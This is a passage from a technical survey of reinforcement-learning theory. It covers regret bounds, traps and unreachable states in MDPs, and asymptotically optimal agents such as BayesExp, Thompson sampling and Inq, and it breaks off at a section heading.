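The other main method, posterior sampling, uses a randomly chosen MDP instead of the most favourable one. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over MDPs, and updates it with experience to get a posterior. At the start of each episode, it draws one MDP from the posterior and follows the policy that would be optimal there. The standard version is *PSRL* (posterior sampling for reinforcement learning). According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), an advantage over optimistic algorithms is that the agent only has to find the optimal policy for the sampled MDP.

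*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) assumes that the true MDP is drawn at random from the prior. Given everything the agent has seen, the true MDP and the sampled one then have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The proof uses this equality in place of optimism. The expected regret in an episode becomes the expected difference between what the agent's policy would earn in the sampled MDP and what it earns in the true one, which again depends on the errors in the model.

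The result bounds Bayesian regret, which is expected regret averaged over the prior. As *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* points out, the agent may still learn slowly in particular MDPs. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with resets, unmodified PSRL attains the best possible leading order of Bayesian regret, even when the prior links the rewards and transitions of different states.

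For communicating MDPs without resets, Agrawal and Jia (*Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, 2017) report a worst-case bound of order *D*√(*SAT*) for runs of at least *S*⁵*A* steps, which would be a factor of √*S* better than UCRL2's bound. Their agent draws about *S* samples, up to logarithmic factors, for each state and action and plans as if it could choose among them, which makes the method optimistic again. They explain that proofs for the setting with resets do not carry over easily, because resets start the agent and the benchmark policy in the same state every episode, and without them the two may follow completely different paths. Their proof, like UCRL2's, uses the diameter *D* to account for this difference.

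### Logarithmic regret

The bounds of order √*T* hold for the worst MDP at each run length *T*. In the lower-bound construction, the advantage ε of the good action shrinks as *T* grows. In a fixed MDP, ε stays the same, so logarithmic regret is possible, as in a bandit with a fixed gap between the arms.

Jaksch and colleagues show that the expected regret of UCRL2 in a fixed communicating MDP is at most of order *D*²*S*²*A* log(*T*)/*g*, plus a constant that depends on the MDP. Here *g* is the difference in gain between the best and the second-best policy. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, determines the exact rate. He presents an algorithm whose expected regret in a communicating MDP *M* is

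*K*(*M*) log *T* + *o*(log *T*),

where *K*(*M*) is the smallest constant possible and *o*(log *T*) stands for terms that grow more slowly than log *T*. The result holds under a mild condition on the class of MDPs. It matches a lower bound that Boone and Maillard proved for all "consistent" algorithms, meaning those whose regret grows more slowly than any power of *T* in every MDP of the class. This excludes algorithms tailored to a single MDP.

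*K*(*M*) is the lowest total loss of reward, per unit of log *T*, for which the agent collects enough evidence to rule out every alternative to *M*. An alternative is an MDP that looks the same as *M* as long as the agent behaves optimally, but in which none of *M*'s optimal policies is optimal. To rule it out, the agent has to take actions that are suboptimal in *M*, each of which loses some reward and provides some evidence.

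Suppose a bandit has two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is 0.6 for the first arm and 0.5 for the second. The alternatives are bandits in which the second arm's probability is above 0.6. Each pull of the second arm provides about 0.0204 units of evidence against the closest of them (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to describe how easily data distinguish two distributions). The agent therefore has to pull it about 49 log *T* times. Each pull loses 0.1 on average, so *K*(*M*) is about 4.9. Over a million steps, the agent pulls the worse arm about 680 times and has a regret of about 68.

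With more than one state, the agent also has to travel to the state where it can test an action, and then back. Boone accounts for this by requiring a plan in which the agent enters every state as often as it leaves it. His algorithm estimates *K*(*M*) as it learns and explores in the proportions that the calculation gives. A tiny change in *M* can make *K*(*M*) jump, so Boone smooths the estimate. The theorem describes only the limit of very long runs. In a run of a given length, terms that grow more slowly than log *T* may make up most of the regret.

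Boone calls this rate "asymptotically optimal regret". Asymptotic optimality is a different property, which requires the agent's expected future reward to approach the best achievable from its current history. In the running example, an agent that has entered the trap meets this requirement immediately, because nothing better is achievable from there, but its regret grows by one unit at every step.

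### A trap that slowly releases the agent

Suppose state 2 of the running example returns the agent to state 1 with probability *p* at each step, whatever the agent does. The MDP is then communicating for every *p* above 0, and its diameter is 1/*p*, the average number of steps the agent takes to leave state 2. The bias span is also 1/*p*, because an agent that starts in state 2 misses one unit of reward at each step until it returns to state 1. If state 2 paid 0.9 per step, the diameter would be the same but the span would be only 0.1/*p*. The table shows when the bound for UCRL2 falls below *T*, with δ = 0.05.

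| Release probability *p* | Diameter | Steps until the bound is below *T* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 137,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 18 million |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.3 billion |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 270 billion |
| 0 | Infinite | Never |

Each time *p* falls by a factor of ten, the required run becomes more than a hundred times longer. The loss from taking *b* once grows only tenfold, from about 11 units at *p* = 0.1 to about 101 units at *p* = 0.01. At *p* = 0 the diameter is infinite, so the bound places no limit on regret.

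A finite diameter therefore gives little protection if it is large compared with the run. UCRL2's average loss per step goes to zero as the run gets longer for any fixed *p* above 0, but however long the run is, *p* can be so small that an agent in state 2 will probably still be there at the end. If *p* is one in a million and the agent takes *b* at the first of 1,000 steps, it has a 99.9% chance of spending the rest of the run in state 2, which is almost as bad for it as a real trap.

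### How optimism leads into a trap

In the running example, action *a* gives a reward of 1, the highest possible. No plausible MDP can offer more, so UCRL2 rates *a* and the untested action *b* equally, and its choice depends on how it breaks ties. To show what optimism does when a higher reward is possible, we change the reward for *a* to 1/2. State 2 still gives no reward, and the agent still cannot leave it.

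At the start, every reward and transition is plausible for both actions. Suppose UCRL2 breaks ties in favour of *a*, which gives 1/2 each time. With δ = 0.05, the agent plans again at steps 2, 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on. At step 129, after 128 trials of *a*, the confidence limits are still so wide that the true average reward for *a* could plausibly be 1. At step 257, after 256 trials, the highest plausible average has fallen to about 0.88. The agent has never taken *b*, so it is still plausible that *b* gives a reward of 1 and leads somewhere just as good. Because it has learned more about *a*, the agent takes *b* at step 257 without any evidence in favour of *b*, and enters the trap.

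If the agent could leave state 2 with probability *p* at each step, this would be reasonable behaviour. The agent would lose (1 + 1/*p*)/2 units of reward on average by trying *b* once, and if *b* turned out to be good, it would benefit for the rest of the run. It could also repeat the test as often as it needed. At *p* = 0, the agent can enter state 2 but not leave it, so the planned visits satisfy Boone's balance condition only if the agent never takes *b*. The agent therefore cannot collect the evidence that *K*(*M*) presupposes.

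After entering the trap, UCRL2 keeps switching between the two actions in search of an exit that does not exist. Jaksch and colleagues note that their algorithm cannot handle states that are unreachable under every policy, because it always assigns them the maximal reward and a small positive probability of being reached. Similarly, an agent in state 2 has never seen a way back to state 1, but its confidence limits never completely exclude one. After a million steps in the trap, divided evenly between the two actions, those limits still allow a release probability of 1.6% per step.

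An agent may also repeat a mistake that it has already learned to avoid. Jaksch and colleagues extend UCRL2 to MDPs that change a limited number of times by restarting the algorithm at growing intervals. This keeps regret sublinear if the number of changes is fixed and the diameter never exceeds *D*. But each restart discards the agent's earlier experience, so it treats every action as untested again. When the diameter is finite, the repeated mistakes add a limited amount of regret. If a change has turned a recoverable error into a trap, the agent cannot recover after making that error again.

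Posterior sampling can also enter the trap. Suppose the prior gives even odds that *b* leads to a state that gives reward 1 forever, independently of what *a* does. The agent then learns nothing about *b* from taking *a*, and each new draw has a one-in-two chance of being an MDP in which *b* is the better action. After ten draws, the probability that the agent has not yet taken *b* is below one in a thousand. A prior that assigned a high probability to *b* leading to the trap would delay this, but it would also keep the agent away from *b* in environments where *b* is the better choice. No learning algorithm can resolve this conflict from experience with *a* alone.

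## Weaker reachability conditions and where they stop

UCRL2's regret bound requires a finite diameter, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The diameter is infinite if the agent cannot reach some states, or if it can enter a state that it cannot leave. States the agent never reaches cannot reduce its reward, but a state it cannot leave may be a trap that permanently does so. Several algorithms achieve sublinear regret even when the diameter is infinite, but the main ones only handle unreachable states.

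### States the agent can never reach

People who define a state space often include states that cannot occur. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives examples from standard test problems. In the Atari game Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. A wall with a hole only in its middle is a valid picture, but no game that starts with a full wall leads to it. In a common taxi simulation, a state combines the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination, and 100 of the 500 combinations can never occur.

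UCRL2 treats unreachable states as highly rewarding and never stops searching for a route to them. In the taxi simulation, the regret of a UCRL2-type algorithm grew linearly when the state space included the 100 impossible states.

### Replacing the diameter with the bias span

The REGAL algorithm of Bartlett and Tewari addresses this problem in weakly communicating MDPs. Like UCRL2, it searches for a plausible MDP with a high gain, but it subtracts a penalty proportional to the bias span from the gain. Its regret bound is of order span × *S*√(*AT*), while UCRL2's bound has the diameter in place of the span.

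In Bartlett and Tewari's example of a one-way move to a better state, the diameter is infinite but the span can be small. If state 1 pays α less than state 2 and the agent crosses with probability ε at each attempt, the span is α/ε, which is the reward the agent misses on average before it crosses. With α and ε both equal to 0.01, the crossing takes 100 steps on average and the span is 1.

A known bound on the span also lets an agent stop searching for unreachable states. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1/2 per step and imagines an unseen state that gives 1 per step forever, which it could reach with probability *p* at each step. In this imagined MDP, the agent forgoes 1/2 per step for 1/*p* steps on average before reaching that state, so the span is 1/(2*p*). If the agent knows that the true span is at most 10, it can reject this MDP once it can conclude from its observations that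 *p* is below 0.05.

REGAL cannot run as described, because the right size of the penalty depends on how often the agent will visit each state and action in the coming episode. Bartlett and Tewari therefore offer two variants. REGAL.C replaces the penalty with a fixed upper limit on the span, which the user must supply. REGAL.D estimates the length of each episode and doubles the estimate when it is too short, so it needs no such limit. But Fruit and colleagues found an error in the proof for REGAL.D, which they tried to repair but could not. The proof replaces an episode's actual length with the estimate, which is at least as large. This is valid in a term that is added to the regret bound, but the proof also does it in a term that is subtracted, which makes the bound too small.

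REGAL.C also had no known feasible implementation until *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues, 2018) introduced SCAL. When planning, SCAL keeps every state's value within a constant *c* of the lowest value. If *c* is at least as large as both the true span and the maximum reward, the regret in a weakly communicating MDP is of order *c*√(Γ*SAT*), up to logarithmic factors, where Γ is again the largest number of next states that one action can lead to.

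Setting *c* too low can make the agent settle on a bad policy, while too high a value only makes the bound larger. The SCAL paper includes an MDP with two states in which staying gives a reward of 1/2 in the first state and 1 in the second, and moving between them gives no reward. The best policy moves to the second state and stays, which gives a gain of 1 and a span of 1. With *c* = 0.6, the best policy within the limit leaves the second state with probability 1/4 at each step. Its gain is only 0.6, so an agent that settles on it loses an average of 0.4 per step forever.

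Fruit and colleagues tested SCAL in an MDP with three states, where one action leads to a poor state with a small probability δ. With δ = 0.005, the diameter is about 200 but the span is only about 1. The UCRL2-type algorithm kept trying to reach the poor state because it had little data on that state, and its regret after 25 million steps grew in proportion to 1/δ. With δ = 0, its regret was linear, while SCAL quickly found the best policy. Fruit and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could work without *c* as an input, but the later algorithms PMEVI-DT and FOCUS, described in the previous section, do not need to be given the span.

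### Why the span does not measure a trap

The bias of a state measures reward relative to the gain from that state, so it leaves out any permanent difference in gain. Fruit and colleagues describe two states that give rewards of 0 and 1, where the agent has no choice of action and switches state with probability θ at each step. The span is 1/(2θ), which grows without limit as θ approaches 0. At θ = 0 the agent stays where it starts, with a gain of 0 or 1, and the span drops to 0. In the running example the span is also 0, although the agent loses one unit of reward per step forever once it enters the trap. A regret bound proportional to the span therefore cannot hold there.

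A limit on the span also doesn't keep an optimistic agent out of the trap. In the previous section, UCRL2 entered the trap because an MDP in which *b* and state 2 both give a reward of 1 was still plausible. That MDP has a span of 0, so no limit on the span rules it out.

Posterior sampling has a related difficulty even without traps. Two published regret bounds for it are proportional to the largest span of any MDP that the prior allows. Fruit and colleagues point out that most continuous priors allow arbitrarily large spans. If θ in their example is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, one MDP in 2,000 has a span above 1,000, and the spans have no finite upper bound.

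### TUCRL: ignoring states never observed

Fruit and colleagues' TUCRL (truncated upper-confidence reinforcement learning) needs no prior knowledge of the span. An agent that ignored every unvisited state would avoid UCRL2's endless search, but might never find the best part of its environment. TUCRL ignores unvisited states more selectively. If the agent has taken an action in some state more than about √(*t*/*SA*) times by step *t*, TUCRL assumes that the action cannot lead from there to an unvisited state. Otherwise, it allows for that possibility.

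This threshold rises over time, so TUCRL periodically rechecks the destinations it has ruled out. With 20 states and four actions, the threshold is about 112 trials at step one million. If the agent has tried an action 500 times by then, TUCRL rules out new destinations for that action. If the agent doesn't try it any more, TUCRL allows those destinations again from about step 20 million.

Ruling out transitions could undermine the optimism argument, because the true MDP may no longer be among the candidates. Fruit and colleagues prove that this does no harm after an initial phase. By then, either the agent has visited every state it can reach, or a plausible route to an unvisited state remains through some action it has rarely tried. The algorithm assumes the maximum gain for unvisited states, so as long as such a route remains, its estimate is at least the optimal gain. The agent takes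 rarely tried actions on at most 2(√(*SAT*) + *SA*) steps, or about 18,000 in a million for this example.

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret bound is of order *D*√(Γ*SAT*) + *D*²*S*³*A*. In the first term, *D*, Γ and *S* describe only the communicating part of the MDP, so unreachable states no longer make the bound infinite. The second term covers the initial phase, in which regret may be linear. In this example, with a diameter of 10, the second term is 3.2 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

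The bound assumes that the agent starts in the communicating set. Fruit and colleagues extend it to multichain MDPs, but only if the agent can return to the start from every state it can reach. The MDP may then contain traps, but none that the agent can reach. In the running example, an agent that starts in state 1 can reach state 2 and cannot return, so the theorem does not apply. It does apply to an agent that starts in state 2, which is already in the trap. Fruit and colleagues consider the assumption common in practice, since tasks with resets satisfy it.

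Without this assumption, TUCRL does not protect the agent from traps. It rules out new destinations only for actions that the agent has tried often enough, so beyond the first few steps it does not stop the agent from trying a new action. In the running example, trying *b* once is enough to enter the trap.

In the taxi simulation, TUCRL learned even with the 100 impossible states included. When Fruit and colleagues removed those states, TUCRL performed about as well as the UCRL2-type algorithm. They also compared TUCRL with SCAL in the three-state MDP with infinite diameter. Averaged over 20 runs, SCAL's regret appeared to grow logarithmically and TUCRL's like √*T*. TUCRL's regret jumped each time it again treated the unreachable state as possibly reachable, which happened less and less often. In these experiments the algorithms used much narrower confidence intervals than the theorems require,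 5% of the full width in the three-state MDP and 1% in the taxi simulation.

### Why logarithmic regret needs prior knowledge

Fruit and colleagues prove that the slower growth of SCAL's regret depends on knowing the span. Their example has two states, *x* and *y*, and the agent starts in *x*. Action *d* gives a reward of 1/2 and keeps the agent in *x*. Action *b* gives no reward and leads to *y* with probability ε. The agent knows everything except ε. If ε is above 0, the agent should take *b* until it reaches *y*, where it can get a reward of 1 per step. If ε is 0, the agent can never reach *y* and should always take *d*.

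No algorithm can satisfy both of the following requirements, even if it knows the length of the run in advance:

- For every ε above 0, the expected regret is below *T*/6 in all runs longer than some fixed polynomial in 1/ε.
- For ε = 0, the expected regret in long runs is at most of the order of log *T*, or of some fixed power of log *T*.

The proof works because the agent's experience is the same for every ε until it reaches *y*. Let *N* be the number of times it takes *b* in *T* steps when ε = 0. Each time adds 1/2 to the regret, which is therefore *N*/2. Now suppose ε is 1/*N* instead. The probability that the agent never reaches *y* is (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, which is above 1/3 if *N* is at least 10. If it never reaches *y*, it earns at most 1/2 per step instead of 1, so the expected regret over all runs is at least *T*/6. If regret at ε = 0 grows only logarithmically, *N* does too, and *T*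 is exponential in 1/ε. For small ε, the agent's expected regret is therefore still at least *T*/6 in runs far longer than the polynomial allows.

For example, an agent whose regret is 10 log *T* when ε = 0 takes *b* about 276 times in a million steps. If ε is 1/276, it has a 37% chance of never reaching *y*, and its expected regret is more than 180,000. Reaching *y* takes 1/ε attempts on average. The table shows how long a run must be for this agent, and for one that takes *b* a total of √*T* times, to make that many attempts.

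| ε | Agent that takes *b* 20 log *T* times | Agent that takes *b* √*T* times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 148 steps | 10,000 steps |
| 0.002 | 72 billion steps | 250,000 steps |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10²¹ steps | 1 million steps |

The agent that takes *b* √*T* times has a regret of √*T*/2 when *y* is unreachable, which grows at the rate observed for TUCRL. SCAL can stop testing earlier because it uses a known limit *c* on the span. The span is 1/ε when ε is above 0, so the limit rules out every positive ε below 1/*c*. If ε is in that range, SCAL's guarantee fails. Fruit and colleagues argue that an algorithm should give up logarithmic regret in the long run rather than risk linear regret for an exponentially long time.

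Testing *b* does little harm here because a failed attempt loses only half a unit of reward and *y* is the better state. If *y* were a trap, repeatedly testing *b* would be dangerous. With ε = 0.001, an agent that takes *b* 1,000 times in a million steps would have a 63% chance of entering the trap.

### Goal-reaching problems with dead ends

In a stochastic shortest path problem, the agent incurs a cost at every step until it reaches a goal, and then starts again. A dead end is a state from which it cannot reach the goal. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues, 2020) excludes dead ends from its main theorem by assuming that from every state some policy reaches the goal in finite expected time. The shortest expected time to the goal from the worst starting state replaces the diameter *D*.

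The UC-SSP algorithm first follows a policy that appears to have a low cost. If the agent has not reached the goal after a certain number of steps, it switches to a policy meant to get there as fast as possible, regardless of cost. When all costs are equal, the regret over *K* episodes is of order *DS*√(*ADK*), up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with *K*. Switching policies cannot help in a dead end, where no policy reaches the goal.

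Tarbouriech and colleagues also give a version that allows dead ends. The agent must know an upper bound *J* on the expected cost of the best policy from the start, and it must be able to return to the start at any step for a cost of *J*. The regret bound then contains *J* instead of the infinite *D*. Entering a dead end becomes a recoverable error because the agent can always reset.

### Multichain MDPs with a simulator

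Some guarantees cover MDPs with reachable traps. Some of these are for online learning agents that can ask a mentor. Others assume a simulator, also called a generative model, which returns a sample of the next state for any state and action the algorithm queries. In the running example, the algorithm can query *b* in state 1 and then query state 1 again, so it can discover the trap without entering it.

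*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (2024) studies how many samples from a simulator an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy. For general MDPs, it supplements the bias span with the longest expected time that any policy spends in transient states. Both are finite in every MDP with finitely many states and actions. In the running example, the span is 0, and the transient time is 1 because an agent that takes *b* leaves state 1 after one step.

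Lee and Ryu's 2026 results for multichain MDPs also use a simulator rather than online learning. Their method gradually improves a policy that gives every action a positive probability. They prove that the policy's gain comes close to the best gain such policies can achieve, which may be well below the optimal gain.

The running example shows how large the gap can be. Any policy that gives *b* a positive probability in state 1 eventually enters the trap, so its gain is 0, while always taking *a* has a gain of 1. Lowering the probability of *b* to one in a million only delays entry to about a million steps on average. Lee and Ryu note that deep reinforcement learning algorithms with a softmax output layer also search only among such policies, because softmax turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero.

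## Asymptotic optimality: acting optimally in the end

The regret bounds in the previous sections depend on counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Such counts are useless in a general environment, where the agent never sees the same history twice. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the example of a chatbot talking to a person who never returns to an earlier state. Theorists who study general environments therefore often use a weaker standard than low regret, called asymptotic optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the reward it can expect from its current position eventually comes close to the best achievable from that position. The standard does not limit how long this takes or what happens in the meantime.

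### Why there is no deadline

The usual class contains every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired precision. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) regard this as the largest class of interest, assuming that the physical universe is computable.

A simple family of environments within this class shows why fast learning can't be guaranteed. The action *up* always gives a reward of 1/2, while *down* gives 0 before step *k* and 1 from then on. The agent does not know *k*, which may be infinite. If it tests *down* every 1,000 steps, it notices the change within 1,000 steps, but if the change never comes, it loses reward at the same rate forever. If it tests at growing intervals, the average loss shrinks, but a late change can go unnoticed for longer. No fixed limit on the number of bad steps holds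 for the whole family. Leike and colleagues think concrete convergence rates are probably impossible for classes as large as the ones they study.

### Strong, weak and in-mean optimality

Let *h*ₜ be the history before step *t*, *V*\*(*h*ₜ) the highest discounted value that any policy can achieve from there, and *V*(*h*ₜ) the value of continuing with the agent's own policy. The gap is

Δₜ = *V*\*(*h*ₜ) − *V*(*h*ₜ).

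Both values are relative to the discount weight that remains at step *t*. Without this scaling, both would shrink to 0 over time and every agent would meet the standard. The three main versions differ in how the gap has to vanish:

| Type | Requirement in every environment of the class |
|---|---|
| Strong | Δₜ → 0 with probability 1 |
| In mean | E[Δₜ] → 0 |
| Weak | (Δ₁ + … + Δₜ)/*t* → 0 with probability 1 |

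Optimality in mean is equivalent to optimality in probability, which requires that for every ε > 0 the probability of a gap above ε goes to zero. Strong optimality implies both optimality in mean and weak optimality. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains, neither of these two implies the other, and both allow infinitely many bad mistakes. Optimality in mean requires the probability of a bad mistake to go to zero, while weak optimality requires the share of time spent on bad mistakes to go to zero.

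*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the difference between strong and weak optimality with a two-armed bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling the better arm must approach 1. Weak optimality only requires that the share of pulls that go to the better arm approach 1. The table applies all three definitions to four agents that differ in when they pull the worse arm.

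| When the agent pulls the worse arm | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| With probability 1/*t* at step *t* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | No | No | Yes |
| With probability 1/*n*, at every step from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 | No | Yes | No |
| With probability 1/10 at every step | No | No | No |

The first agent makes about 14 wrong pulls in a million steps and never stops making them. It is strongly optimal because *V* weights each future action by its probability, and the probability of a wrong pull goes to zero. The second agent's wrong pulls are also rare, but each one is certain in advance, so with γ = 0.99 its value is at least 0.0033 below the optimal value whenever a wrong pull is due, however late in the run.

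The third agent makes a random choice of arm at each step 2ⁿ and keeps that arm until step 2ⁿ⁺¹. The probability that it chooses the wrong arm goes to zero as n grows, so it is optimal in mean. But with probability 1 it chooses the wrong arm infinitely many times, and at the end of each such stretch it has spent more than half of all its steps so far on the wrong arm.

### An agent in a trap counts as optimal

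All three definitions compare the agent with the best policy from *h*ₜ, the history the agent itself has produced. In the running example, every policy has a value of 0 once the agent is in the trap, so the gap is 0 too. The agent then meets all three definitions in this environment, although its regret keeps growing.

Requiring one agent to succeed in a whole class does not change this. An agent that always takes *b* is strongly optimal in both the running example and the version with *a* and *b* swapped. In one it earns 1 at every step, and in the other it enters the trap at the first step and has no gap afterwards.

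Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that their definitions count an agent as optimal even if it actively pursues a policy that leads to a "hell" it cannot escape. They consider this unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps, and note that the PAC criterion for MDPs has the same problem. Cohen and colleagues agree that strong optimality does not make an agent useful, but argue that we can still require the agent to make the best of whatever situation it is in. Leike and colleagues add that the standard gives the agent no incentive to avoid traps. They would prefer guarantees for finite times, but think these are probably impossible in general environments without further assumptions. Asymptotic optimality limits regret only if the agent can recover from its earlier errors.

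### What deterministic agents can achieve

The first existence results concern deterministic environments, in which the same actions always lead to the same observations and rewards. An agent that tests unfamiliar actions one at a time can miss rewards that require persistence. Suppose *up* gives a reward of 1/2, while *down* gives 0 until the agent has chosen it 29 times in a row and 1 from then on. An agent that only tries *down* once at a time never finds the larger reward.

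Lattimore and Hutter's agent therefore explores in bursts. It works from a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step *t*, it starts a burst with probability 1/*t*, during which it chooses actions at random for about log *t* steps. With geometric discounting, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1. Lattimore and Hutter explain that a suitable fixed sequence can replace the random choices, so a deterministic agent can also be weakly asymptotically optimal.

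Their proof first shows that the agent settles on one environment as its model. An environment that conflicts with the history once is ruled out for good, and the true environment never conflicts with it, so the agent changes its model only finitely often. Suppose the final model led to poor behaviour on average. The agent would then start infinitely many bursts at times when the optimal policy would do noticeably better. Once the bursts were long enough, the agent would have the same small chance in each of choosing the optimal actions for an entire effective horizon. Eventually it would do so and observe something that contradicts the model. But the final model never conflicts with the history, so it cannot have led to poor behaviour on average. The bursts take up a share of the time that tends to zero, and account for about 95 of the first million steps.

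The theorem gives no time by which the agent will succeed. In the example with 29 steps, the bursts first become long enough at about step 4 × 10¹², and a random sequence of 29 actions has a 1 in 537 million chance of being all *down*. If the agent otherwise always chooses *up*, it will typically take around e^39,000 steps to find the reward, a number with about 17,000 digits.

The result also depends on the discount function. Under the weights 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)), half of the remaining weight at step *t* lies in the next *t* steps. A thorough test that starts at step one million must therefore last until step two million. Suppose each step of testing gives up ε in reward. If the agent runs infinitely many tests, each one lowers its average value up to that point by at least ε/16, so the average gap never goes to zero. If it runs only finitely many, it fails in an environment where a later test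 would have unlocked a higher reward. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that with these weights no agent of the kind they consider is even weakly optimal.

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable deterministic agent can be weakly optimal, whatever the discount function. If a program can calculate the agent's next action, an environment can run the same program and give a reward of 1 only for a different action. The agent always earns 0, although it could earn 1 at every step. They do not think this rules out good agents in practice. The environment is designed against one agent and is about as complex as that agent, so it matters mainly if the world is adversarial. According to Cohen and colleagues, a simple modification of the argument shows that no computable randomised agent can be strongly optimal either.

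Strong optimality fails for every deterministic agent, computable or not, under any computable discount function. Suppose *up* always gives a reward of 1/2 and *down* always gives 0. With γ = 0.99, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the remaining weight, so an agent that is about to choose *down* 29 times in a row has a value about an eighth below the best. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so there is a step *T* after which it never does so again. A second environment is identical until step *T*, but 29 consecutive choices of *down* after *T* unlock a reward of 1 per step. The agent never unlocks this reward, because both environments look the same to it, and it earns at most 1/2 per step. The policy of always choosing *down* after *T* has a value of about 0.75. The gap stays at about 1/4 or more, so the agent is not strongly optimal in the second environment.

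### Randomised exploration

This proof treats the agent's actions as a fixed sequence. A deterministic agent either starts another block of 29 steps or does not, and each start creates a gap of about an eighth. A randomised agent can start a block with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, so that it starts infinitely many blocks while the expected loss at each step goes to zero. In 2016, Leike and colleagues still called it an open question whether randomised agents can be strongly optimal. Cohen and colleagues answered it in 2019 with Inq ("inquisitive reinforcement learner"), an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon stays bounded.

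Random exploration has to be well directed to work in general environments. In a bandit, an agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* learns which arm is best. But suppose an opportunity exists only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. So on average the agent tests the opportunity only once in an endless run, and it has a 29% chance of never testing it.

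Three agents avoid this problem with Bayesian methods. Each starts with a prior that gives every environment in a countable class a positive probability.

*Thompson sampling* generalizes the posterior sampling method described earlier for MDPs. The agent draws an environment, follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and then draws again. A fraction ε of the discount weight lies beyond the horizon. This fraction shrinks over time, so the agent follows each new policy for longer. With γ = 0.99, the horizon grows from 459 steps when ε is 0.01 to 917 steps when ε is 0.0001.

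*BayesExp*, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, chooses exploratory actions by how much information it expects to gain from them. It measures this gain by how far the posterior is likely to move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the expected gain is above a threshold, the agent follows the most informative policy for an entire effective horizon. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward under its posterior. The threshold falls over time, but if the prior has finite entropy, the total information to gain is limited, so the agent explores less and less often.

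*Inq* also seeks information, but it makes a new random choice at every step. For each length *m*, it finds the *m*-step plan with the highest expected information gain, which Cohen and colleagues call an expedition. At each step, it may take the next action of an expedition that starts now or of one that could have started up to *m* − 1 steps earlier. It does so for each of these with probability

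min{1/(*m*²(*m* + 1)), η × expected information gain},

where η is a constant. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose a single action would reveal for certain which of two models is correct. The expected gain is 0.69 if the models are equally probable and 0.056 if one of them has a probability of 99%. With η = 1, Inq makes this test with probability 1/2 in the first case, because of the upper limit, and 5.6% in the second.

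To complete an *m*-step expedition, the agent generally has to choose it *m* separate times, which is very unlikely for long expeditions. But if the agent committed to finishing every expedition it started, its value would drop sharply infinitely often, so it would not be strongly asymptotically optimal.

The proof for Inq uses the finite entropy of the prior. Let ρ be the probability of following a given *m*-step expedition. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of ρ^(*m*+1) over all steps is at most *m*η times the entropy of the prior, divided by the prior probability of the true environment. This bound can be enormous, because the prior probability falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, but it is finite, so ρ goes to zero. Because ρ depends on the expected information gain, the agent eventually has almost nothing left to learn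 from any *m*-step plan. It can therefore predict the results of all its options over any fixed number of steps, which is enough to act well if the horizon is bounded. If the horizon grows without limit, it may grow faster than the agent can learn, and Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent can be strongly optimal in that case.

| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee | Condition on discounting |
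|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Random actions in bursts of log *t* steps | Weak, in deterministic environments | Geometric |
| BayesExp | Most informative policy for an effective horizon | Weak | Horizon grows more slowly than *t* |
| Thompson sampling | Optimal policy of a randomly drawn model for an effective horizon | In mean | None |
| Inq | Informative plans, with a new random choice at each step | Strong | Bounded horizon |

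Cohen and colleagues (2020) describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and colleagues proved that it is asymptotically optimal in mean and left open whether it is also weakly asymptotically optimal.

Cohen and colleagues compared computable approximations of three Bayesian agents, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, in grids where one cell gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. In a 10 × 10 grid, averaged over 50 runs, all three performed about equally well. In a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling. The agents could plan only six steps ahead, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that the Thompson sampling agent acted at random whenever it drew a model in which the reward was more than six steps away. The other two always had a reason to visit new cells.

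### Why Thompson sampling is optimal in mean

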